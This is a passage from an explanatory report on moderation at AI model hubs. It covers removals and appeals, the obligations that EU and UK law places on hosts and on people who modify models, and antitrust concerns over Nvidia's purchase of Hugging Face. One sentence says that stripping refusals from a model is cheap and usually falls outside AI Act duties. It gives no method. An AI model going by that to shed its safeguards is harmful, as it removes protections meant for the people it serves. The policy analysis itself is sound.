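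### Removal and appeal

A hub that removes uploads quickly will sometimes remove one by mistake. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after the Recording Industry Association of America complained that it broke copyright protections. GitHub restored it after a public outcry and legal advice that the complaint was mistaken. It then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints, and offered to connect them with legal help in more than 40 cases between June 2021 and September 2023.

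Legal help may not be enough for developers who want to stay anonymous. Under US copyright law, they have to reveal their identity to contest a removal, so they may prefer to accept a mistaken one. A hub can let people use a pseudonym to appeal decisions made under its own rules.

People harmed by a model need a way to appeal too. When the artist SamDoesArts complained to Civitai about a model that imitated his style, staff replied that they would keep such models and hold a contest for the best imitation. Users had no independent person to appeal to.

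When a hub publishes its reasons for removing uploads, outsiders can check whether it treats similar ones alike. GitHub publishes the full text of government removal requests. Hugging Face had listed ten government and industry requests by November 2023. It had blacked out part of one about Xi Jinping and had listed no request for the separate removal of a voice model named after Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi.

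A hub should suspend downloads of suspected malware at once and warn people who already have the file. Other cases are usually less urgent, so the hub can restrict access for a few days while someone who wasn't involved in the first decision hears from both sides. It should keep a private copy of anything it removes, unless possessing it is illegal, so it can reverse a mistake.

### What the law asks of hosts and modifiers

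Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal uploads it doesn't know about, but once it learns of one, it must act quickly to keep that protection. Hosts must also explain removals to the uploader. Platforms above a certain size must offer an appeal too, but this requirement doesn't cover very small firms such as Civitai, which reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

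The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported only 11–12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought that Hugging Face probably had fewer. Counting users understates a hub's importance, because one developer may download a model and build it into a product that millions of people use.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for model hubs. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI "nudification" apps, as the European Commission announced that month. How the Act applies to hubs matters to Hugging Face, because Transformer, the site that published Stokel-Walker's article, reported in June 2026 that the platform hosted such tools targeting senior US politicians.

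The AI Act's bans apply to putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. They therefore most clearly cover the people who offer or use these apps, even if the apps are published as free open-source software. A hub that only stores someone else's files is probably not covered directly, but the Digital Services Act requires it to act if it learns that an upload is illegal. A hub that also runs the app for visitors faces more legal risk, because it may be putting the system into service itself.

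Adapters make the ban harder to apply. A general image model, an adapter for nudity and an adapter trained on one person's face may each have lawful uses, and the illegal combination may exist only on a user's computer.

People who modify models have few duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it usually escapes these duties, however dangerous the result. Laws on hacking and other crimes still apply.

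British law goes further for some content. Its ban on indecent images of children covers data that someone could convert into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale conclude that this would include some image generators. They also think a language model able to reproduce the substance of a terrorist manual would probably fall under a law against spreading information useful to terrorists. A hub cannot practically search millions of models for everything they might produce, so it must rely heavily on specific reports.

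### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

The fairness of the rules also depends on who enforces them, and Hugging Face is due to get a new owner. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

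Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue of $150 million, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). This suggests that Nvidia is paying mainly for the hub's position. Hugging Face has 18 million users and supports chips and cloud services that compete with Nvidia's.

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia's chips. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's official filing on the deal includes his promises of openness and support for other chipmakers, but not the promise that users won't need Nvidia's own.

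Nvidia could keep all these promises and still favour itself. It could make its own chips the default for one-click deployment, for example, or rank models that run best on them higher in search results. Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models, so it would both host and judge its competitors' uploads. A vague rule on dangerous models would make favouritism hard to detect, because Nvidia could remove a rival's model on safety grounds and leave up a similar one of its own.

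Regulators are examining whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal could harm competition. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI or a way to hurt rivals. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that European regulators are examining the neutrality pledge and that ten civil society organisations have asked for an investigation.

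The EU may not be able to review the deal under its usual rules, which normally require at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU sales. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is well below that. The EU did review Nvidia's earlier purchase of Run:ai, another company below the threshold, but Nvidia challenged the EU's right to do so. Bologa expects the EU's top court to rule in December 2026.

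A personal promise isn't enough because Nvidia's leadership can change. Huang left his post on 12 November and returned on 1 December. EconoTimes reports that the plan for Hugging Face survived his absence, but a future chief executive might disagree with it. Regulators could make neutrality a condition of approving the deal and require Nvidia to publish how the hub ranks models and why it removes them. An independent auditor could then upload comparable models for Nvidia's and rivals' chips and check whether the hub treats them alike.
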